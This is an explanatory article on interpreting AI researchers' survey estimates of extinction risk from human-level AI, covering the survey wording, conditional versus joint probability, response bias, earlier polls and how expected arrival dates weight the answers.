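# How to read AI researchers' survey estimates of extinction risk if human-level AI is built

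## What exactly are the researchers asked, and what do they answer?

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the research organisation AI Impacts asks people who publish at leading AI venues what they expect from the technology. Katja Grace has led all four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Many of the questions are about when AI will be able to do things such as fold laundry, write a bestseller or do every human job. The survey's headline figure comes from a question about the long-run effect of human-level AI on humanity. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome labelled "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

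Respondents had to suppose that human-level AI will exist at some point, and the question gave extinction as an example of the outcome whose probability they were estimating. The summary "AI researchers see a 5% risk of extinction from AI" leaves out that assumption and treats the example as the whole outcome.

The most recent answers available date from October 2023, because the results of the 2024 round had not appeared by March 2026. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". In March 2026, a user of the prediction-market site Manifold who had opened a market on the new median, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), postponed its deadline to wait for the results.

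### The wording

AI Impacts defines human-level AI for its respondents, using the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which Müller and Bostrom (2016) had used in an earlier poll of experts, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* uses the same definition.

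Read literally, this demanding standard excludes a system that outdid every scientist but could not wire a house as cheaply as an electrician. It is more lenient about adoption, because it requires only that somebody could build the machines, so HLMI could exist while most people still had their jobs.

The impact question begins, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then say how positive or negative they expect "the overall impact of this" to be on humanity, "in the long run", by dividing 100% among five kinds of impact: "extremely good" (with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

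An answer of this kind is a conditional probability: the probability of one thing given that another is true. Write A for an extremely bad long-run impact and B for the existence of HLMI at some point. The respondent estimates P(A|B), which reads "the probability of A given B" and has the definition

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

wherever P(B) is greater than zero. Suppose that it rains on 20 days out of 100, and that on 10 of those rainy days the bus comes late. Then P(late and rain) is 0.10, P(rain) is 0.20, and P(late|rain) is 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%. A commuter who gives even odds of a late bus if it rains has made no forecast of rain, and has offered no view about the bus on dry days. In the same way, a respondent who puts 5% on "extremely bad" has given no opinion about how likely HLMI is.

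Respondents estimating when HLMI will be feasible are told to assume something different, that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Half of them give the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half give its chance of existing within 10, 20 and 40 years. The combined 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2047. A separate random group answers a parallel question about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That question doesn't include the assumption about disruption.

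In 2022 AI Impacts added questions that name extinction directly, because "extremely bad" might include much milder outcomes. The three current variants all concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the first, respondents give the probability that "future AI advances" cause this. In the second, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third, new in 2023, repeats the first and adds "within the next 100 years". None mentions HLMI or includes a condition for respondents to assume.

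| Question | What respondents must assume | What they estimate | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | HLMI will exist at some point | Chances of five kinds of long-run impact | 2,704 |
| Timing of HLMI | No major negative disruption to science | When HLMI will be feasible | 1,714 |
| Timing of FAOL | Nothing stated | When machines could do every occupation | 774 |
| Extinction, first variant | Nothing stated | Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 |
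| Extinction, second variant | Nothing stated | Chance that inability to control AI causes it | 661 |
| Extinction, third variant | Nothing stated | Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 |

### The people who answered

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 authors who had published in 2022 at any of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025), the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, reports that 1,607 of those addresses failed. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

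In a pilot, the survey team offered $50 to one random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, with a charitable donation as an alternative. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The median respondent took about 16 minutes to finish the survey.

The 2022 round was smaller. It went to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 738 of them (17%) responded.

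AI Impacts assigned most questions at random, both to keep the questionnaire short and to find out whether wording changes the answers, so no respondent saw every question. Each person received at most one of the three extinction variants, which is why the numbers of answers in the table differ so much. The third variant has 655 answers because about a quarter of respondents received it, not because the others declined to answer. Everyone received the impact question, and the software probably did not let anyone continue without answering it.

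### The answers

The headline figure is a median, the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. If five people answer 0%, 2%, 5%, 8% and 35%, the median is 5% and the mean is 10%, because the one high answer raises the mean but not the median. A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more and at least half gave 5% or less. It does not refer to 5% of people, a confusion that AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns against.

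| Long-run impact of HLMI | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 26% | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 14% | 9% | 5% |

The 2023 means add up to 100% because each respondent's five numbers do, but the medians add up to only 75%. AI Impacts takes the middle answer for each outcome separately, so there isn't necessarily a "median researcher" who holds all five of these views.

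Over time, the figures for the two extreme outcomes look like this:

| Round | "Extremely bad": median | "Extremely bad": mean | Gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | "Extremely good": median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | – | – | 20% |
| 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% | 10% |
| 2023 | 5% | 9% | 38% | 10% |

The median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5% for seven years, but the other columns suggest that opinion did change. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. If more than half had done so, the median would have been at least 10%, double its actual value. In 2023 the share giving at least 10% fell to 38%, while 58% gave at least 5%. About a fifth of respondents therefore gave an answer from 5% up to just below 10%, and the median fell among them. With so many answers in that range, the median can stay the same even when answers above and below it change considerably. Between 2016 and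 2022, for example, the share who thought an extremely bad outcome at least as likely as not tripled, from 3% to 9%.

It is harder to say whether researchers really became less worried between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey drew on four more venues. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample, but their detailed comparison covers forecast dates and not the impact question. Completion rates also differed, with 73% of respondents finishing the survey in 2022 and 95% in 2023. If less worried respondents were more likely to quit in 2022, that would have raised the 2022 mean, and part of the later fall would not reflect a change in opinion.

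Answers vary much more between individuals than between years. In 2023, 42% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that one in ten put it at 25% or more. Almost two thirds of all respondents gave both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes a probability above zero. Some 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad". Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely good".

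Respondents' backgrounds explain little of this disagreement. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both industry and academia, and it was also 5% whether respondents took their first degree in Asia, North America or elsewhere. Seniority made a modest difference at most. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field. Grace and colleagues conclude that when answers differ this much, few of them can be close to the truth. They describe their respondents as experts in AI who may lack any special skill at forecasting.

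### Do worried researchers answer more often?

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to respond than their colleagues, the published figures would be too high.

AI Impacts replies that most recipients could not have known what they were accepting or declining. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned no risks, though it named the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have found out more. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, but they could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentions extinction.

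Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts also considered a worst case for the extinction questions, in which the 5% who dropped out were the least concerned respondents and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped the question. The median would still have been 5%.

AI Impacts' best evidence that enthusiasts don't account for the 5% median comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10% chose "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest. Among those who chose "very little" or "a little", meaning the topic had come up in a few conversations at most, the median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for respondents as a whole. These people are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on the survey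 out of concern about AI.

The argument is weaker against the opposite kind of self-selection, where researchers decline to take part because they find the subject silly or harmful. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't responded. Only twelve used it, too few to draw conclusions from, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

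Among respondents, 58% gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5%. The response rate was 15%, so by a rough calculation, the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same. That gap of nine percentage points is plausible. It would lower the median somewhat, but only a far larger gap would make answers of 5% or more rare among AI researchers.

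The known differences between respondents and non-respondents do not point to a large bias in either direction. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry, women and highly cited authors were less likely to respond. Industry and academia gave the same median. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes of both kinds, but they made up only about a tenth of both respondents and non-respondents. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America, so more responses from Asia might have raised the result.

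*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite concern, that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People tend to enter a field because they expect it to succeed. Their dates for HLMI may therefore be too early, but the effect on their answers about its impact is less clear, since someone can expect rapid progress and dread the result.

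O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities of catastrophe treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides the diversity and uncertainty of their views. In their own mid-2024 survey, which yielded 4,260 usable responses, they used an open question to ask researchers which one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while malicious use, misuse and misinformation each drew around 10%.

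The objection about diversity applies more to the 5% headline than to the survey, whose full distribution shows that researchers' answers vary widely. The 3% does not contradict the 5% either, because the two numbers measure different things. A researcher can think misinformation is nearly certain and extinction has a one-in-twenty chance, and name misinformation as the greater worry. The same caution applies to newer polls about policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but a researcher could hold that view whether they put the risk of extinction at 2% or 50%.

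## Why does the question assume that human-level AI will exist, and how do people take that?

The assumption is older than the AI Impacts surveys. Müller and Bostrom wrote it for an online questionnaire they sent out in stages between November 2012 and May 2013. The team behind the 2016 survey copied their sentence but left out one word.

### The original questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 replies. The groups were participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its risks, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. Müller had organised the 2011 conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the other two.

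The impact question came last, after questions about promising research approaches, when human-level AI would arrive and how soon far more capable machines might follow. Like the AI Impacts version, it assumed that human-level AI will exist and used a five-part format, with "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" as the worst option.

| Group | Replies | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
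| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 18% |

These are means, so they are comparable to AI Impacts' means of 14% for 2022 and 9% for 2023, not its 5% median. The overall 18% depends heavily on who was invited. People from the AGI conferences sent 42% of the replies and gave the highest mean. The two groups most like the people AI Impacts later surveyed, the Greek association and the most cited authors, had a combined mean of 7%, weighted by number of replies.

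The habit of leaving out this assumption began in the paper that introduced it. Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts see a 31% chance of "this development" turning out bad or extremely bad, without repeating that the experts had to assume HLMI would exist. They also printed the results under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", although they had asked about machines that could match a typical person in most professions.

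### What changed in 2016

Müller and Bostrom had set a lower bar for HLMI, which only had to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most". Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, raised the bar to the present standard, which covers every task. They did so partly out of fear that earlier respondents had taken HLMI to mean a fairly low level of performance, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

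Respondents before and after 2016 therefore assumed different definitions of human-level AI. Machines that could do most office and factory work as well as an average employee, but could not do original science, would meet the older definition but fall far short of the newer one.

It isn't obvious how the stricter standard should affect the answers. More capable machines could do more damage, but a world that has reached the higher level has already survived the lower one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that used a standard between the two, machines that can collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome among its 524 participants was 2%, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025). That figure and the 7% mean in Müller and Bostrom's technical groups are slight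 evidence that weaker standards go with lower estimates. But the surveys also differ in their dates and respondents, so the definition may not be the cause.

The description of the worst outcome also changed. The older questionnaire explained "extremely bad" as "existential catastrophe", Bostrom's term for extinction or a comparably permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Since 2016, respondents have seen the looser wording "e.g. human extinction".

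A smaller change in wording affects the assumption itself. Müller and Bostrom asked how positive or negative the impact "would be", which suits an imaginary case, while AI Impacts asks what impact respondents "expect", which suits a forecast.

### Why assume it at all?

Müller and Bostrom give no reason for the assumption, but the polls they reviewed suggest one. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 50 of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Without the assumption, a low risk estimate from such a person could mean that they think HLMI would be harmless or that they think it will never arrive. Asking them to assume that HLMI will exist rules out the second reading, so their estimate reflects their view of its effects.

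Müller and Bostrom urged people in their letter to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had argued since the 1970s that AI research rested on a mistake, refused. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he told them, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other non-respondents by personal email and got three more replies. Those replies gave no sign of a large group of non-respondents who expected human-level AI much later, but three are too few to rule one out.

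Few of those who responded ruled out HLMI entirely. When asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 90% chance of existing, 28 people (16.5%) ticked "never". They may not have thought HLMI impossible, since someone who is 80% sure it will come should also tick "never". Only seven people (4.1%) ticked "never" for a 50% chance, and two (1.2%) for a 10% chance.

About 30 people agreed that "no method will ever contribute" to HLMI, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. Most of them must have either left the timing question blank or, inconsistently, given a date by which HLMI was as likely as not.

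Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their average dates. AI Impacts keeps such answers in its timing forecasts, and in 2023 Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years. The impact question has no "never" option, so a respondent who considers HLMI impossible still has to give five numbers that add up to 100%.

### Learning, imagining and joining

To "assume" something can mean reasoning as if you had learned it was true, or imagining that you had made it true. If a man learns that his neighbour has left home with an umbrella, he has a reason to expect rain, because she probably looked at the forecast. He has no such reason if he only imagines handing her an umbrella at the door.

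A respondent can interpret the assumption that HLMI will exist in two ways. On the learning reading, she supposes she has found out that HLMI will exist, updates her other beliefs to fit, and then judges how likely an extremely bad result is. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test, and it gives the ordinary conditional probability P(A|B). On the imagining reading, which philosophers call counterfactual supposition, she adds HLMI to the world as she believes it to be and changes as little else as possible.

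A respondent may also overlook the assumption and estimate the probability that HLMI will exist (B) and that the result will be extremely bad (A). This joint probability, P(A and B), can never be higher than the conditional probability, P(A|B).

The three can differ widely. A respondent might think society is as likely to be careless about AI as cautious. She puts the chance of an extremely bad result at 2% if a cautious society builds HLMI and at 18% if a careless one does. She also believes that only a cautious society could build it, because the work would take decades of patient cooperation, and that such a society would have a 60% chance of succeeding. Her probability that HLMI will exist is therefore 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

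If she learns that HLMI will exist, she can infer that society is cautious, so her answer is 2%. The definition of conditional probability gives the same result, (0.30 × 0.02) / 0.30 = 0.02. If she imagines HLMI arriving in the world as it is, she has to allow for a 50% chance that society is careless, so her answer is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 18%, or 10%. Her joint probability of HLMI and extinction is 0.30 × 0.02, or 0.6%.

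The table adds two respondents who agree with her about the dangers and about society, but not about who could build HLMI.

| Who could build HLMI, with a 60% chance of success | Chance of HLMI | Learning | Imagining | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a cautious society | 30% | 2% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Either society | 60% | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Only a careless society | 30% | 18% | 10% | 5.4% |

All three respondents answer 10% on the imagining reading, because they agree on how dangerous HLMI would be in each kind of society. Their answers range from 2% to 18% on the learning reading, because each infers something different from HLMI's existence about the society that built it. The first respondent's 2% is a valid conditional probability, but her estimate of the risk from careless development is nine times as high.

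The wording favours the learning reading. Respondents assume that HLMI "will" exist and say what they "expect", as in a forecast. When the same team wanted people to consider an unreal situation, it asked them to "imagine" it. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the full questionnaire for that round, respondents estimate how much less progress there would have been if only half as many researchers had worked on AI over the past decade. But the words "for the purpose of this question" mark the existence of HLMI as a stipulation, and a respondent may not feel obliged to work out what else would have to be true.

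The answer format discourages respondents from giving joint probabilities (the chance that HLMI is built and has a given outcome), because the five boxes must add up to 100. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 30% chance of being built would have only 30 points to distribute if she answered jointly. She might notice the mistake, or she might put the other 70 points somewhere, most naturally under "more or less neutral", since HLMI has no impact if it doesn't exist. In 2023 the mean for that option was 21%, so at most 30% of respondents can have given it 70 points or more. The share who did so by mistake is presumably lower, because some people who gave a high "neutral" figure meant it.

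### How people judge an "if"

Psychologists have studied a similar task, in which people judge how probable a statement of the form "if p then q" is. In three experiments reported in *Conditionals and conditional probability*, Evans, Handley and Over (2003) told participants how often each combination of p and q occurred, including cases where one or both were absent, and compared the participants' judgments with three possible rules.

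The experiments ruled out one possible reading, taken from elementary logic, in which "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. Half of the participants gave the conditional probability of q given p, and most of the rest gave the joint probability of p and q.

A simpler design shows how the mistake arises. Nakamura, Shao and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Conditionals in the East*, repeated an experiment that Politzer and colleagues (2010) had run with French participants. People saw seven chips: three black squares, one white square, two black circles and one white circle. They then judged the probability of "if the chip is square, then it is black" for a chip picked at random. Three of the four squares are black, so the conditional probability is 3/4, while the joint probability of picking a black square is 3/7, because there are seven chips in all.

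More than 60% of the French participants gave the conditional probability, and about 15% gave the joint one. Politzer and colleagues suggested that the joint answer takes fewer steps, because a person can count black squares among all the chips without setting the circles aside. A survey respondent would make the corresponding mistake by forgetting to set aside the futures without HLMI.

Nakamura and colleagues gave the same task to 175 Chinese and 197 Japanese students. Like the French students, they judged that a round chip made the statement neither true nor false. But they were more inclined to take all seven chips into account when estimating probabilities, especially when the statement was a bet. This could matter for the survey, because in the 2023 comparison of HLMI forecasts by region, 624 of 1,609 respondents (39%) had taken their first degree in Asia. It is unclear, though, whether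 researchers judging their own field would show the same tendency.

AI researchers will probably give fewer joint answers. According to Nakamura and colleagues, people do not give joint answers for everyday conditionals such as "If global warming continues, then Hamburg will be flooded", which is much closer to the survey question than a statement about chips. Joint answers also become less common as people practise the task, and those who give the conditional probability tend to score higher on cognitive ability. In *Thinking about conditionals*, Evans, Handley and colleagues had 120 participants complete three reasoning tasks to test whether the two kinds of answer reflect different ways of processing a conditional. Young children often treat "if p then q" as "p and q", but *People Like Logical Truth* describes this habit as fading in older participants.

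Researchers have paid less attention to the imagining reading. In *The probability of causal conditionals*, Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues report three experiments on ordinary statements about causes and their counterfactual versions. The results supported the view that people judge such statements by conditional probability. This gives some reason to expect the learning reading even from respondents who hear "assume" as "imagine". The reason is weaker in a case like the cautious society, where respondents have to ask what they could infer about HLMI's makers from the fact that it exists. Many may have skipped that step in a survey that took about 16 minutes.

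All this evidence is indirect. Zhao and colleagues (2009), who studied how people estimate conditional probabilities, treat the meaning of P(A|B) as separate from that of "if B then A". AI Impacts tells researchers what to assume and then asks for probabilities, rather than asking them to rate an "if" sentence. This does part of the Ramsey test for them. The laboratory proportions are better read as a warning that the joint reading exists than as an estimate of how many researchers adopt it.

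Another mistake is to reverse the condition and estimate P(B|A), the probability that HLMI exists given an extremely bad outcome. Doctors and patients can make the same mistake by confusing the chance that a sick person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is sick. Suppose that HLMI exists in 80 of 100 equally likely futures, and that six of the 100 turn out extremely badly, four of them with HLMI. Then P(A|B), the probability of an extremely bad outcome given HLMI, is 4/80, or 5%, while P(B|A) is 4/6, or 67%.

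Someone who made this mistake would give a very high answer if he believed that AI is the most likely cause of any future catastrophe, even if he thought a catastrophe unlikely. Such answers are rare. In 2023, only one respondent in ten gave "extremely bad" a probability of 25% or more, and some of those people surely meant it. The format also makes the mistake less likely, because respondents divide their probability among outcomes and are never asked how likely HLMI is.

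### Has anyone asked the respondents?

AI Impacts' question testing could have shown how people take the assumption that human-level AI will exist, but its *FAQ* includes no findings about this. According to the *FAQ*, AI Impacts tested and refined its questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant. The impact question dates from 2016, when the team developed the questionnaire through interviews with machine learning researchers. In 2023, the team interviewed researchers and students about the new questions.

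The interviews did turn up misreadings elsewhere. In their preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues suggest, based on their experience testing questions, that some people include physical work when they think about automating occupations but not when they think about automating tasks. If so, some respondents to the impact question may be assuming a machine that thinks better than any human but cannot lay bricks, which is less than the definition requires.

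In the same preprint, Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood another set of hypothetical questions. When asked to imagine that AI research had received half as much of some input, such as funding or researchers' effort, far more respondents than the team expected answered that progress would have fallen by 0% or by 100%. It is harder to think about a past that didn't happen than a possible future, but these answers suggest that technical training doesn't prevent people from misreading a hypothetical question.

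The 2016 survey may have collected more direct evidence of how respondents understood the question. After the impact question, about a tenth of them saw an optional box inviting comments on how they had interpreted it, and another tenth could say which considerations had mattered to them. AI Impacts' results page for that survey gives the answers to the impact question but not those comments.

Even without such evidence, we can work out how much a joint reading could change the answers. The joint probability equals the conditional probability multiplied by the probability of HLMI. For a respondent who is 90% sure that HLMI will exist, a conditional probability of 5% becomes a joint probability of 4.5%, a difference that rounding would probably hide. For one who gives HLMI a 20% chance, 5% becomes 1%. When Müller and Bostrom asked when HLMI would have a 90% chance of existing, more than four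 fifths of respondents did not tick "never". If today's researchers are at least as confident, a joint reading hardly affects most answers. Any effect it does have is to lower them, so correcting for it could raise the median but not lower it.

Reading the question as a request to imagine that HLMI exists could shift answers in either direction. This reading would raise risk estimates for respondents who expect HLMI to come from a careful society and lower them for those who expect it to come from a reckless race. The published results don't separate these two groups.

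### What is a sceptic's answer worth?

Some readers object that the assumption produces meaningless answers from people who think HLMI will never exist. Such people have had no reason to consider its effects and may enter any five numbers that add up to 100. The objection has mathematical support for someone who gives HLMI a probability of exactly zero, because probabilities conditional on HLMI are then undefined.

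Hardly anyone in these surveys seems to rule out HLMI entirely. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only seven people said the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%, and the combined forecast from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues' 2016 survey gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. HLMI is also defined only by performance, so a respondent who thinks machines will never be conscious or have aims of their own can still accept that they might one day do every task better and more cheaply than people.

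A conditional judgment can be useful even when the condition is unlikely. An engineer who gives a dam a one-in-ten-thousand chance of failing this year can still say which streets would flood. But the sceptic's judgment about HLMI is harder to make, because the engineer already knows how dams fail. If the sceptic learned that HLMI will exist, he would have to accept that his theory of intelligence was wrong, and his view of the consequences would depend on which part of the theory he gave up.

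A sceptic who gives HLMI a 1% chance might see two ways he could be wrong. Intelligence might need less understanding than he supposed, in which case HLMI would be a collection of excellent tools with a 2% chance of an extremely bad result. Or machines might be able to acquire purposes of their own, in which case the chance would be 30%. If he splits his 1% equally between the two, his estimate of the risk if HLMI is built is 16%. If he gives 0.8% to the tools and 0.2% to the machines with purposes, it is 7.6%. He would hardly notice a shift of 0.3 percentage points in his beliefs, but it more than halves his estimate. The same shift would make almost no difference to the estimate of someone who gives HLMI a 90% chance.

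A sceptic's answer is therefore legitimate but fragile. It deserves less weight than an answer from someone who expects HLMI and has thought about what would follow, but the survey's median counts both equally.

There are probably too few sceptics to change the result much. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 16.5% of respondents ticked "never" for a 90% chance of HLMI. Suppose the same share of the 2023 respondents were sceptics, and that all of their answers were worthless. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. If every sceptic had given 5% or more, removing them would leave just under half of the remaining respondents at 5% or above, and the median would fall slightly below 5%. If every sceptic had given less than 5%, removing them would raise the share at 10% or above to 46%, and the median would still be under 10%. If we instead count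 as sceptics only the 4% who ticked "never" for a 50% chance, the median would stay at 5% or above in both cases.

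## Does the answer depend on when human-level AI arrives?

Respondents to the impact question assume only that HLMI will exist "at some point", which could be 2030 or 2130. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the scenarios leave unclear what the hypothetical AI could do and when. The definition of HLMI covers every task, which resolves much of his complaint about capabilities. He is right about the timing, though, because each respondent has to supply her own range of dates, and the risk she reports is an average over them.

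### How dates enter the answer

Write E for an extremely bad long-run impact and H for the existence of HLMI at some point (the A and B of the earlier definition). Divide the future into periods, and let t stand for any one of them. Then

P(E|H) = Σ P(E | H arrives in t) × P(t|H), summed over all periods t.

The answer to the impact question is a weighted average of the risks if HLMI arrives in each period. Each period's weight is the chance that HLMI arrives then, given that it arrives at all.

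Suppose two respondents, Ana and Ben, agree on how dangerous HLMI would be if it arrived on any given date, but disagree about when it will arrive.

| Arrival of HLMI | Risk if it arrives then | Ana's chance of arrival then | Adds to Ana's answer | Ben's chance of arrival then | Adds to Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 20% | 50% | 10.0 points | 10% | 2.0 points |
| 2035–2060 | 8% | 30% | 2.4 points | 30% | 2.4 points |
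| Later | 2% | 20% | 0.4 points | 60% | 1.2 points |
| Total | | 100% | 12.8% | 100% | 5.6% |

Ana's answer is 12.8% and Ben's is 5.6% only because she expects HLMI sooner, but anyone who saw just those two numbers would think she was more than twice as worried about the technology. Identical answers can also mislead. Carla puts the risk at 5.6% whenever HLMI arrives, so her answer matches Ben's even though they disagree about the risk in every period.

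The chances of arrival in the table add up to 100% because respondents must ignore the possibility that HLMI never arrives. Dev gives HLMI a 25% chance of arriving before 2035, a 15% chance in 2035–2060, a 10% chance after that and a 50% chance of never arriving. Dividing each of the first three chances by their total of 50% gives the same weights as Ana's. If he also shares her view of the dangers, he gives the same answer as her, 12.8%, even though he thinks there is only a 50% chance that HLMI will ever exist.

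An average always lies between its smallest and largest components. Each 2023 respondent who answered 25% or more must therefore, if consistent, believe that HLMI arriving in some period would carry a risk at least as high as their answer. A respondent who answers 0% must think the risk is zero at every arrival date they consider possible.

### Would a later arrival be safer?

Many forecasters think the risk depends on when human-level AI arrives. In written comments for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

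Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* describes how an extra decade might change the world. AI at least as capable as today's would have spread through the economy, and governments, companies and individuals would have grown used to it and would probably be better prepared for more advanced systems. But the world could also be more dangerous in some ways, because AI-generated propaganda might have damaged public debate and the threat from engineered diseases might have grown.

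In *Forecasting thread*, the forecaster elifland (2022) applied the formula explicitly, estimating the risk of catastrophe for each arrival period and weighting it by the chance of arrival in that period. The total was 50.45%, close to elifland's direct guess of 50%. Extra time seemed most valuable if safety depends on hard technical work, and nearly irrelevant if ordinary precautions are enough. Its effect on political coordination was unclear, because the leading developers in a later race might care less about safety than today's do.

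elifland knew of no earlier survey that had asked how the risk varies with the arrival date. AI Impacts' respondents may therefore hold any of these views. Some may think a late arrival safer, some may think it more dangerous, and others may never have considered the matter.

### The dates respondents expect

The three published rounds produced these combined forecasts for HLMI, shown beside the answers to the impact question.

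| Round | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of HLMI by | "Extremely bad": median | "Extremely bad": mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 5% | 9% |

Grace and colleagues get these years by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of dates and probabilities, then averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and reports that the combined curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. A respondent who held these dates would give a fifth of the weight in her impact answer to HLMI arriving by 2031, three fifths to it arriving between 2031 and 2110, and a fifth to it arriving later.

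The weights are approximate because respondents to the timing question assume undisrupted science and can answer "never", but they still show how long a period the impact question covers. The 5% is an average that may depend mostly on systems built much later, so reading it as a forecast about the systems of the next few years could mislead.

Respondents disagree widely about when HLMI will arrive. Among those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, but about 15% gave 4% or less and about 15% gave 75% or more. Suppose one researcher answers 4% and another 75%, but both are sure that HLMI will come eventually and agree that the extinction risk is 10% if it comes within 20 years and 2% if it comes later. The first would put the overall risk at 2.3% (0.04 × 10% + 0.96 × 2%) and the second at 8% (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2%). One estimate is below the 5% median and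 the other is above it, though the two researchers disagree only about timing.

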